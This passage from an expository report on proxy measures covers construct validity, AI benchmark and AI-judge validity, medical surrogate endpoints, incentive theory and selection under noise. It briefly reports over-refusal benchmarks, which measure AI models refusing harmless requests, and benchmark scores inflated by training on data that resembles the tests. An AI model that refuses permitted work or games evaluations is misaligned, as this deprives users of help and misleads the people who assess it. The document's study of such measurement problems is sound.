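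In the report's notation, M₁ = V + ξ₁ and M₂ = V + ξ₂. If the discrepancies ξ₁ and ξ₂ are unrelated to V, the covariance between the two measures is the variance of V plus the covariance of ξ₁ and ξ₂. Measures that share a method tend to share part of their discrepancies. Suppose V accounts for 40 percent of the variance in each score, the shared method for another 40 percent, and unrelated random error for the rest. The scores will correlate at 0.80, which looks like excellent agreement, but half of that correlation comes from the method. If the second measure used an unrelated method with the same share of variance, the correlation would drop to 0.40.

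Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, found a modern version of this problem in a score for detecting when two AI models disagree about whether to refuse a request. The score compares the wording of the first 50 characters of the two responses. A quick way to validate it is to search the same 50 characters for refusal phrases and check whether the score picks out the pairs in which only one response contains such a phrase.

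The score did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.985. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When a judge read the complete responses to decide whether each model had refused, the AUC fell to 0.592. For instance, when asked about the best way to steal a car, one model began by describing a thinking process and the other with "I cannot provide", but both went on to refuse. The score and the phrase search had both depended on the models' habitual openings.

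Judgements of refusal are debatable, so Weon and Kang ran a more controlled test on HotpotQA questions, which have known answers. The proxy label depended on whether the expected answer appeared in the text. The researchers kept the score, the labelling rule and the judgements of correctness the same, and changed only how much text the score and the rule used. With 50 characters, the score predicted correctness no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.184 higher for the proxy label. With 120 or more characters, the gap was at most 0.045. Someone who checked only the proxy label would have picked the 50-character version as the best.

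The shared text doesn't fully explain the result, because the score still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.634 when Weon and Kang applied the rule only to the text after the first 50 characters. The opening of a model's response apparently gives some indication of whether the expected answer will appear later, which is different from whether the model gets the question right. The audit can't show how common the problem is, because it covered only 20 cases, mostly variations on a few tasks, and 13 were undecided.

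### Is the practice too statistical?

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept Cronbach and Meehl's logic but think well-being researchers apply only the statistical half of it. One piece of evidence for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-question survey, was a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and interview-based ratings of how active and self-directed they had remained. The field regards this as adequate, but nearly everything in well-being research seems to correlate with nearly everything else, so it is hard to say which result would have counted against the scale.

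Another popular questionnaire, PANAS, asks people whether they feel attentive, alert, strong and so on, but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and stress. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. This method can identify words that efficiently summarise the others, but it can't show which feelings matter most to a good life.

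Two respectable measures of well-being can disagree. People's evaluations of their lives follow income more closely, while their reports of their feelings more closely follow things like having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because these evaluations respond more to circumstances such as income. But Alexandrova and Haybron point out that if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, income may matter less than people thought.

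They propose that validation studies also discuss what they call normative validity, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about the construct. Psychologists have no training in this, and philosophers themselves disagree about how much life satisfaction matters, but a paper could still state which theory of well-being its scale relies on, so that readers who reject the theory know to reject the scale. Cronbach and Meehl already asked for this in 1955, so the criticism applies to how people use their method, not to the method itself.

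Lange and Grünbaum (2023) argue in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that, even with better practice, correlations can reassure a sceptic only if the sceptic is willing to revise a theory of well-being in response to data. Someone who thinks philosophical reasoning alone can settle what makes a life go well has no reason to be reassured by them.

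Software makes it even easier to skip the theory. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers who convert texts into lists of numbers, calculate the distance between them and call the result "novelty" or "creativity". The calculation is repeatable, but two papers can be far apart either because one has a new idea or because they use different jargon.

### Must the attribute cause the score?

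The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues have a more basic objection, that a network of correlations is not enough to make a test valid. In their view, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. The number of books in a child's home, for example, probably correlates with vocabulary, school grades and reading scores, just as a measure of reading ability should. But an improvement in the child's reading does not increase the number of books, so counting them does not measure reading ability.

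*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this causal view with the modern one, in which validity is a property of an interpretation of scores. The American testing standards also take the modern view.

One reply is that people can't see causes directly, so they still need something like Cronbach and Meehl's network to find them. That network includes experiments. For example, if researchers make students anxious and their anxiety scores don't change, something is wrong. On this reading, Borsboom's account defines validity, and construct validation is a way to find out whether a test has it.

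It is harder to reply for scores that combine several things. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs. Desai and colleagues note that the parts of such a composite need not correlate with each other. The signs together make up what doctors mean by the baby's condition, so there may be no single attribute that causes the total. Borsboom could say that Apgar is a useful summary but not a measurement. School quality may well be similar, in which case the school board should defend its choice of components instead of looking for a hidden cause.

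The causal view is still useful to someone who wants to act on a score, because applying it means checking whether M would respond if V changed. Establishing that raising M would raise V requires a separate causal test.

### How AI benchmarks fare

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, found in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were trying to measure, though 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

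Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it calculates with larger ones. The percentages in the review are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

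Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for problems such as models scoring too close together, and checked whether the benchmarks for each concept ranked the models in the same order. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often disagreed. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as it did with another reasoning benchmark.

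How strongly two benchmarks correlated depended more on whether they shared a scoring format than on whether they measured the same concept. In a regression predicting the correlation, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an AI judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept vanished. The teachers' ratings in the invented table show the same pattern.

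BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One of its questions asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly. In the same study, accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

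Some results were more encouraging. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests, to measure something that refusal benchmarks could not. As intended, models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks may mean that "bias" covers several different things, in which case each benchmark could be a good measure of one of them.

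Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate the capabilities behind benchmark scores. Psychologists would use factor analysis, but larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main factor it finds is close to a measure of model size. Computer scientists have instead adapted scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, by replacing size with capability estimates extracted from benchmark scores. This method ignores measurement error and fits the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than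 the adapted scaling laws. This is progress, but Kearns still checked the model against other benchmarks, which may share the same errors.

### Do AI judges notice what matters?

Many evaluations now use one AI model to judge another's answers. Researchers have mostly tested whether these judges stay consistent when someone changes the length, layout or order of the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass these tests. A good judge must also change its verdict when the meaning of the answers changes.

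Chen and colleagues tested how well seven AI judges can tell whether scientific claims go further than the evidence allows. They edited sentences containing such claims. Some edits changed only the format, register or word order, while others made the claim broader, for example from one river basin to all basins, or stronger, such as by deleting "may". Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. They also discarded edits that padded out a sentence, because the annotators could not agree whether these changed the claim. To compare the judges fairly, they asked for graded scores and set each judge's threshold so that at least 90 percent of its verdicts stayed the same after edits that did not change the claim.

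On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. The best judge changed its verdict after 56.1 percent of the edits that mattered, and the worst after 9.3 percent. All seven detected broader claims more often than stronger ones, and they detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21 percent of the time.

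Most of the seven models were small and cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The test also covers only one kind of judgement. Still, it shows that a judge's consistency is poor evidence of its validity. This matters more when developers train models on the judge's verdicts.

Agreement with human labels can also mislead. Chen and colleagues built a simple predictor that uses only surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public datasets of paired answers, it picked the preferred answer 55 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did best on a dataset of human votes, so either that dataset is flawed or people choose answers partly for their length. A judge with the same preference will agree with the voters for a reason unrelated to quality.

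### Before anyone tried to raise the score

Almost all of this evidence comes from people or models that were not trying to raise the score. The students in Cronbach and Meehl's example had no reason to want a particular result on the anxiety questionnaire. If an employer used it for hiring, applicants would learn to give calm answers, and the correlation of 0.68 with the older scale would be little help in judging who was really calm.

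Cronbach and Meehl recommend checking how much scores change when people are told to "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth". They also suggest looking at the effects of coaching. If coaching for an intelligence test improves both the score and the pupil's schoolwork, the test has responded to a real change. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. But few validation studies include such an experiment, and testing one kind of coaching doesn't show how scores will respond to everything else people may try later.

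AI benchmarks are a partial exception, because developers were already working to improve their scores when researchers collected the data. Bean and colleagues explain that this can spoil a benchmark even without cheating, since developers keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Desai and colleagues found that the relations between benchmarks were fairly stable across models released before and after October 2024. That is reassuring for comparing existing models, but nobody in the study had tried to raise the score on one benchmark as far as possible.

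The same goes for the school board's correlation of 0.44 between the reading test and the history ratings. The board calculated it from pupils whose teachers had not yet drilled them for the test, and it would have to collect new ratings once the drilling began.

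## Acting on a proxy instead of only observing it

Suppose the school board does collect new ratings and finds that the reading test still predicts how well pupils follow their history lessons. It still doesn't know whether a school that raises its scores will improve its pupils' understanding, because that depends on how the school raises them.

### Why a good predictor may be a poor lever

In the most favourable case, the action affects the goal only through the proxy. For example, glasses help short-sighted pupils learn mainly by letting them see the board, so an eye test taken with the glasses on is a fair guide to whether the glasses will help.

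Other actions affect the goal through paths that bypass the proxy. A pill that kept pupils awake would increase the hours they spend paying attention, but it might also make them anxious and disrupt their sleep. Its total effect on learning is the effect through attention plus the effect through everything else, and the harm from the second can outweigh the gain from the first.

The proxy and the goal may also share a cause without either affecting the other. Parents who come to parents' evenings probably have children who learn more, because interested parents both attend and help with homework. If the school paid parents to attend, attendance would go up but the homework might not improve.

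A similar problem occurs in AI research. Newer families of language models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, and they also have newer architectures. But *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmark tasks. Both changes happened over the same years, so someone who copied only the new architecture might get little of the improvement.

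A correlation in existing data can't distinguish between these cases or show whether anyone will act on a prediction in a way that helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success. In contrast, a data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University increased graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

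### The nail factory

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explains the difference between paths with an old story about Soviet nail factories. The authorities judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth supposes that the economic value of a factory's nails depends on their number, size and strength. Adding a machine changes only the number. If a second machine takes the factory from 10,000 nails a day to 20,000, the extra nails are as good as the old ones, so the number of nails is a sound proxy for choosing how many machines to run. Changing the mould affects both number and size. A smaller mould might also take the factory to 20,000 nails a day, and so score the same on the proxy as the second machine, even if all the nails were too short to hold two planks together.

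Whether a proxy is sound depends on the action someone is choosing. Wentworth calls a proxy a bottleneck if it lies on every path from the action to the goal. The number of nails is a bottleneck for machines but not for moulds. A smaller mould can still help, since a factory making giant nails would improve both their number and their size by shrinking them. Wentworth expects harm once people have made the easy improvements and more of one quality means less of another.

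### A drug that fixed the proxy

Medicine has the most developed methods for deciding when one measurement may stand in for another. Outcomes that patients care about, such as survival, can take years to appear, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or cheaper measurement such as blood pressure. About 60 percent of new drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the last two decades relied on surrogates, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026).

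One surrogate that seemed reasonable in the 1980s was the number of extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. After a heart attack, patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress them. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), known as CAST, tested whether suppressing the beats would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo. They stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

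| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3 percent of the patients on the drugs and 3.5 percent of those on placebo, a difference NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called highly significant. If M is how well the extra beats are suppressed and V is survival, this is proxy failure in the strict sense. The drugs even increased deaths from irregular rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent.

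The researchers could not explain why. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A smaller trial that looked for side effects but had too few deaths to compare would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains that under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

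Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. The surrogate must predict the endpoint, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of the endpoint. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment that a patient received, then

P(V | M, Z) = P(V | M)

Once a doctor knows a patient's M, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast of V. Encainide and flecainide cannot have met this condition. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death, and the treatment affected that risk in no other way, patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo.

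The condition is hard to establish in advance. It applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate can meet it for one drug and fail it for another. Researchers also need data on V to check it, and surrogates are meant to avoid the wait for those data. If researchers find no effect of the treatment on V beyond what M accounts for, their trial may have been too small to detect one.

Some researchers have instead tried to estimate what proportion of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) object that this requires untestable assumptions. They consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but say the criteria have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate is valid.

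### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate, the surrogate improves the outcome, and every path from the treatment to the outcome passes through the surrogate. They called this the surrogate paradox.

An invented example shows how it can happen. 1,000 heart patients have extra beats, and a drug can affect their survival only by suppressing those beats. In 600 of the patients, suppression reduces the risk of death from 15 to 5 percent. In the other 400, it raises the risk from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody can tell the two groups apart. The drug suppresses the beats in all 400 patients whom suppression harms, but in only 100 of the 600 whom it helps.

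| | Patients with beats suppressed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 110 |
| Suppression in everyone | 1,000 | 90 |
| The drug | 500 | 140 |

Suppressing everyone's extra beats would save 20 lives, yet the drug causes 30 additional deaths. A doctor who looked only at treated patients would miss the drug's harm. Suppression would seem to help, because 13 percent of the patients whose beats the drug suppressed die, compared with 15 percent of the other treated patients.

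The two averages cover different people. The average benefit of suppression is for all 1,000 patients, but the drug suppresses the beats of 500, and most of those 500 are better off without suppression. A bottleneck is therefore safe only if a change in the proxy has a similar effect on everyone the action reaches. The machines in the nail factory meet this condition because one more nail of the same size is worth about as much as the last.

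*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, patients with a better surrogate must tend to have better outcomes, whether or not they receive the treatment. Second, at least as many treated as untreated patients must exceed any given level of the surrogate. Third, among patients with the same level of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The invented drug fails the third condition, because 15 percent of patients whose beats were not suppressed die with the drug and 11 percent die without it. Researchers can check this condition once they have counted the deaths, but they have to assume it for a new drug.

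Even when the average outcome improves, some patients may be worse off. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a population in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never harms anyone, and Prentice's main condition holds. The treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but 23.5 percent of people would have a good outcome without the treatment and a bad one with it. Their real-world example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a type of irregular heartbeat but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them.

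### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can learn more about a surrogate by comparing many randomised trials. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the final outcome, then check how well the first predicts the second across trials. The usual measure is R², the proportion of variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. Buyse and colleagues call this relationship between effects trial-level surrogacy. They distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, which means that patients with a better surrogate value tend to have a better outcome.

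A surrogate can predict outcomes well at the individual level and still fail at the trial level. When patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes contains no remaining invasive cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a complete response suffered relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of those who did not. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses was almost no help in predicting its effect on those events.

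Buyse and colleagues suggest several reasons. Patients with less dangerous tumours tend both to respond completely and to live longer, so the two outcomes share a cause. A treatment may also have harmful effects that bypass the tumour's response. And doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose cancer did not disappear. If the stronger treatment works, patients given a drug that produced fewer complete responses may survive just as long. This can happen even with a surrogate that captures the whole effect of the original treatment, because doctors acted on the surrogate result. Critics of the analysis replied that 12 trials are few and that the treatments in them differed widely. Those are reasons to doubt the estimate of 0.03, but they are not evidence that complete response is a good surrogate, and that evidence is still missing.

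Disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, has been a better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive early breast cancer, for treatments given after surgery. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level R² between the two was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). It takes about 6 years for 20 percent of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20 percent to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. The analysis excluded one outlying trial, so the result should be treated with some caution. Disease-free survival also counts deaths, so this M includes part of V, which makes their agreement less surprising.

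Even when a surrogate is strongly related to the outcome, a small improvement in it may not matter. Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a worthwhile effect on the outcome. Suppose we predict from past trials that survival will improve by half as much as the surrogate, give or take 4 percentage points. A drug that improves the surrogate by 6 points might then change survival by anywhere from −1 to 7 points. The surrogate has to improve by more than 8 points before the low estimate is positive.

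A validated surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers once used the time until the disease got worse as a surrogate for survival. When few treatments were available after that point, ten trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the relation can weaken as more of these later treatments become available, because survival then depends more on what happens after the disease gets worse. A drug that works in a new way raises a similar problem, because it may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had.

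### What regulators accept

Regulators accept many surrogates without strong published evidence of this kind. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach et al., 2024) examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's table that trials had used as primary endpoints for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them (59 percent), it found no meta-analysis (a study combining the results of several trials) that compared the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on a clinical outcome.

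For the other 15 surrogates, Wallach and colleagues found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 surrogate-outcome pairs. Only 59 of the pairs had a reported correlation or R². Ten of those 59, or 17 percent, had at least one result that the researchers classed as high-strength, meaning a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72.

In *More Than a Question of Correlation*, Grupstra, Starokozhko and colleagues (2026) examined 14 biomarkers that trials first used as surrogates to support European approval of heart and metabolic medicines between 2008 and 2023. They found earlier validation studies for only four. Thirteen of the 14 were used for medicines with an orphan designation, given to medicines for rare diseases, and a rare disease may never have enough trials to compare.

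A lack of published evidence does not show that a surrogate is bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA officials also consider biological mechanisms, laboratory models and the agency's own analyses of trial data. The agency's unpublished analyses could be good evidence, though outsiders cannot check them. Mechanisms alone deserve less confidence, since there was also a plausible mechanism behind suppressing extra heartbeats. The FDA can also correct mistakes. The agency says its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* leaves out surrogates that supported accelerated approval if later trials failed to confirm the benefit.

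Some surrogates do have good support. Joseph Ross, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, told Craven (2024, *Study*) that two strong ones were protein in the urine, for certain kidney diseases, and how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, for chronic lung disease.

### Paying for one task out of two

A teacher may well teach differently if the school board pays for higher test scores, whereas a patient's heart rate doesn't change because a researcher will publish it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what employers should do when they can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their main examples was the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

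In a simple version of their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The score M equals the effort spent on basic skills plus random noise. The goal V depends on both kinds of teaching. The board pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point of M, and the teacher then chooses whatever combination of pay and effort suits her best. The best bonus for the board is

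α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

B₁ is the value of one more hour on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on thinking. The teacher gives up k hours of teaching thinking for each extra hour on basic skills. In the denominator, r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c measures how quickly extra effort on basic skills becomes more burdensome.

Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth $10, an hour on thinking is worth $15, and the test has no noise. If the two tasks do not compete, k is 0 and the best bonus is $10. If each extra hour of basic skills takes 0.4 hours away from thinking, the best bonus falls to 10 − 0.4 × 15, or $4. If it takes away 0.8 hours, the formula gives −$2, so the board should pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. Noise would reduce a positive bonus further, because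 the board would have to compensate the teacher for the risk. If teaching one skill made it easier to teach the other, k would be negative and the best bonus would be higher than $10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless, that an hour on either task is equally tiring, and that the builder will do some work without a bonus. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder spend all the time on speed, while a penalty for speed makes the builder spend it all on care. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage.

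A small bonus would rarely make anyone abandon a task completely, because few tasks are perfect substitutes. The result also depends on the worker being willing to do the unmeasured task without extra pay. If teachers on a fixed wage would not teach thinking at all, removing the bonus would not make them teach it.

Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the model predicts. American makers of electronic components could sell through their own employees or through independent agents, who typically work on commission. Firms were more likely to use their own employees when each person's sales were hard to measure, and this difficulty was the best predictor of their choice. In fast-food chains, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits. In the model, strong rewards for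 today's sales do less damage when the person running the restaurant owns it, because an owner bears the cost of neglecting it. Both patterns may also have other explanations.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. If one teacher taught only basic skills and another taught only thinking, the board could pay the first by results and the second a fixed wage. Neither would have to neglect one task to do the other. This would work only if pupils can learn basic skills and thinking separately, which seems doubtful for reading.

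### What has to move together

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a model by the economist George Baker, in which an imperfect measure of a worker's contribution leads the worker to put effort in the wrong places. Baker argues that a good performance measure responds to the worker's actions the same way the goal does. A correlation between the levels of the measure and the goal does not show this.

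Suppose test scores and real learning correlate at 0.80 across schools, mostly because both depend on pupils' families. An extra hour of teaching raises both the score and learning by 1 point, while an extra hour of drilling raises the score by 2 points but doesn't improve learning. A teacher whose bonus depends on the score will spend the hour drilling. Nobody could have predicted this from the correlation alone, because it comes mostly from differences between families, which the teacher cannot change.

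A measure that correlates weakly with learning can be better for this purpose. Results on a second test might vary so much by luck that they correlate with learning at only 0.20. If an hour of teaching raises the score on this test and an hour of drilling does not, paying teachers by that score encourages them to teach rather than drill. The test would still be an expensive basis for pay, because teachers would want compensation for the risk of bad luck.

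More precisely, each action's effect on M should be proportional to its effect on V, with the same ratio for every action. If that ratio is 1, no action changes the discrepancy ξ, however large ξ already is. The glasses and the extra nail machine nearly meet this condition, while drilling and small moulds violate it. The condition depends on which actions people can take, so it may stop holding when somebody thinks of a new one.

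### Checking the gains with a second test

Schools can partly check this condition with an audit test. It covers roughly the same skills as the test that counts, but nobody's job or diploma depends on it, so teachers have little reason to drill for it. If pupils have really learned more, their scores should rise on both tests.

Klein and colleagues did this kind of audit when they compared Texas's state test with the federal NAEP test. For each point that fourth-graders gained in reading on the state test, their NAEP scores rose by only about a quarter to half a point. Researchers call the rest of the state-test gain score inflation.

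This resembles a single medical trial, and what works in one state may not work in another. The later national study by reardon and colleagues is closer to a comparison across trials. The correlation it found between changes on the two kinds of test is a little below the 0.85 that Wallach and colleagues required for high-strength evidence about a surrogate. Even that comparison is too favourable to the tests, because medical trials assign treatments at random and states do not. If better-educated families move to a state, its scores may rise on both tests without any change in teaching. Scores in one state can also be seriously inflated even when the relation across the country is strong.

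An audit test works only while teachers have no reason to prepare for it. If the board also paid for gains on the audit test, teachers would have a reason to drill for it too.

### Value capture

In all these cases, the people raising the score can still tell it apart from the goal. A principal who keeps weak pupils home on test day knows that this teaches them nothing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different process, value capture, in which people adopt the metric as their goal.

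In Nguyen's account, people start with rich and subtle values, or are still working out what they value. They then enter a setting where those values are presented in a simplified form, often as a number, and begin to base their decisions on the simplified version. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier but end up caring about the number of steps, so that taking a day off to rest a sore knee feels like a failure.

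A teacher can change in the same way. At first she may want her pupils to be curious, and use test scores as a rough check. After ten years of meetings about scores, she may think that a good lesson is one that raises them. By her own standards ξ is now zero, as it would be for someone who defines temperature as whatever the thermometer shows. She no longer looks for signs that a high score is misleading, such as a pupil who passes every test but never picks up a book.

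Simple metrics also have advantages. A step count is easy to understand, and it gets some people walking who otherwise wouldn't. A person can also choose a metric deliberately and drop it when it stops being useful. Nguyen is concerned about people who let an institution's measure determine what they care about, because the institution designed it for large numbers of people rather than for their particular lives. The argument rests mainly on examples like these, so it doesn't show how often value capture happens.

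If teachers commonly come to believe that scores are the purpose of teaching, this weakens one of the remedies in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In the model, a fixed wage works because teachers are willing to teach thinking without a bonus. Teachers who hold this belief may keep drilling students even after the board stops paying for scores.

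## What selecting the highest score does to measurement error

A school board that picks the highest-scoring school is partly selecting for good luck, even if no teacher drills for the test. How much this matters depends on how noisy the scores are. The same is true when people choose among many job applicants, drugs or website designs.

### How much of a high score is real

In the simplest case, V and ξ are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and average zero, so that a score of zero means an average school. The expected goal value of a school with score M is then

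E(V | M) = R × M, where R = var(V) / (var(V) + var(ξ))

If both variances are 1, V and ξ have the same distribution, so on average each contributes 2 to a score of 4, and R is 0.5. More generally, R is the slope of the line that best predicts V from M. That slope is the covariance of V and M divided by the variance of M, and the covariance is var(V) because ξ is unrelated to V. If the average school scores μ instead of zero, the expected value of V is μ + R(M − μ).

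R is the share of the variation in the score that is due to the goal. It is a kind of reliability, but in a wider sense than psychologists use, because both lasting and random errors lower it.

Statisticians call this pull towards the average "regression to the mean". For the smallest fifth of North Carolina's schools, where 56 percent of the variance in gains did not last, R was at most 0.44. If one of them gained 10 points more than the average for its size, its expected real advantage was at most 4.4 points. Schools with the lowest gains will likewise tend to do better the next year, even if the state's assistance team achieves nothing.

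### The best of 100

Now suppose the board picks the highest-scoring of 100 schools, again with both variances equal to 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is the expected goal value, and the other half is measurement error.

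A board that expected 3.55 will be disappointed, but it has still chosen well. A school picked at random has an expected value of 0, and the truly best school has an expected value of about 2.51, so the board gets 71 percent of the gain that perfect measurement would have given it. A school that scores 3.55 has less than a 1 percent chance of being worse than average.

| Schools to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal value |
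|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With more schools to choose from, the overestimate grows, but so does the selected school's goal value, so under these assumptions harder selection never makes the outcome worse on average. The same applies to best-of-n selection with a reward model, as long as the model's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal. Other kinds of error can give very different results.

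### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this disappointment can occur even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose that three investments are all worth zero, and that an analyst estimates each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 such investments, the highest averages about 2.

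The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, because error is then less likely to determine which option scores highest. If the true values of the three investments are 1 apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. The original paper gave overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader alerted them to an error in their simulation.

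Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. When several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the firm that most overestimates the oil tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that a bidder with a perfect estimate would rarely win. Against nine rivals who each bid their own noisy estimate, it would win only if all nine guessed too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

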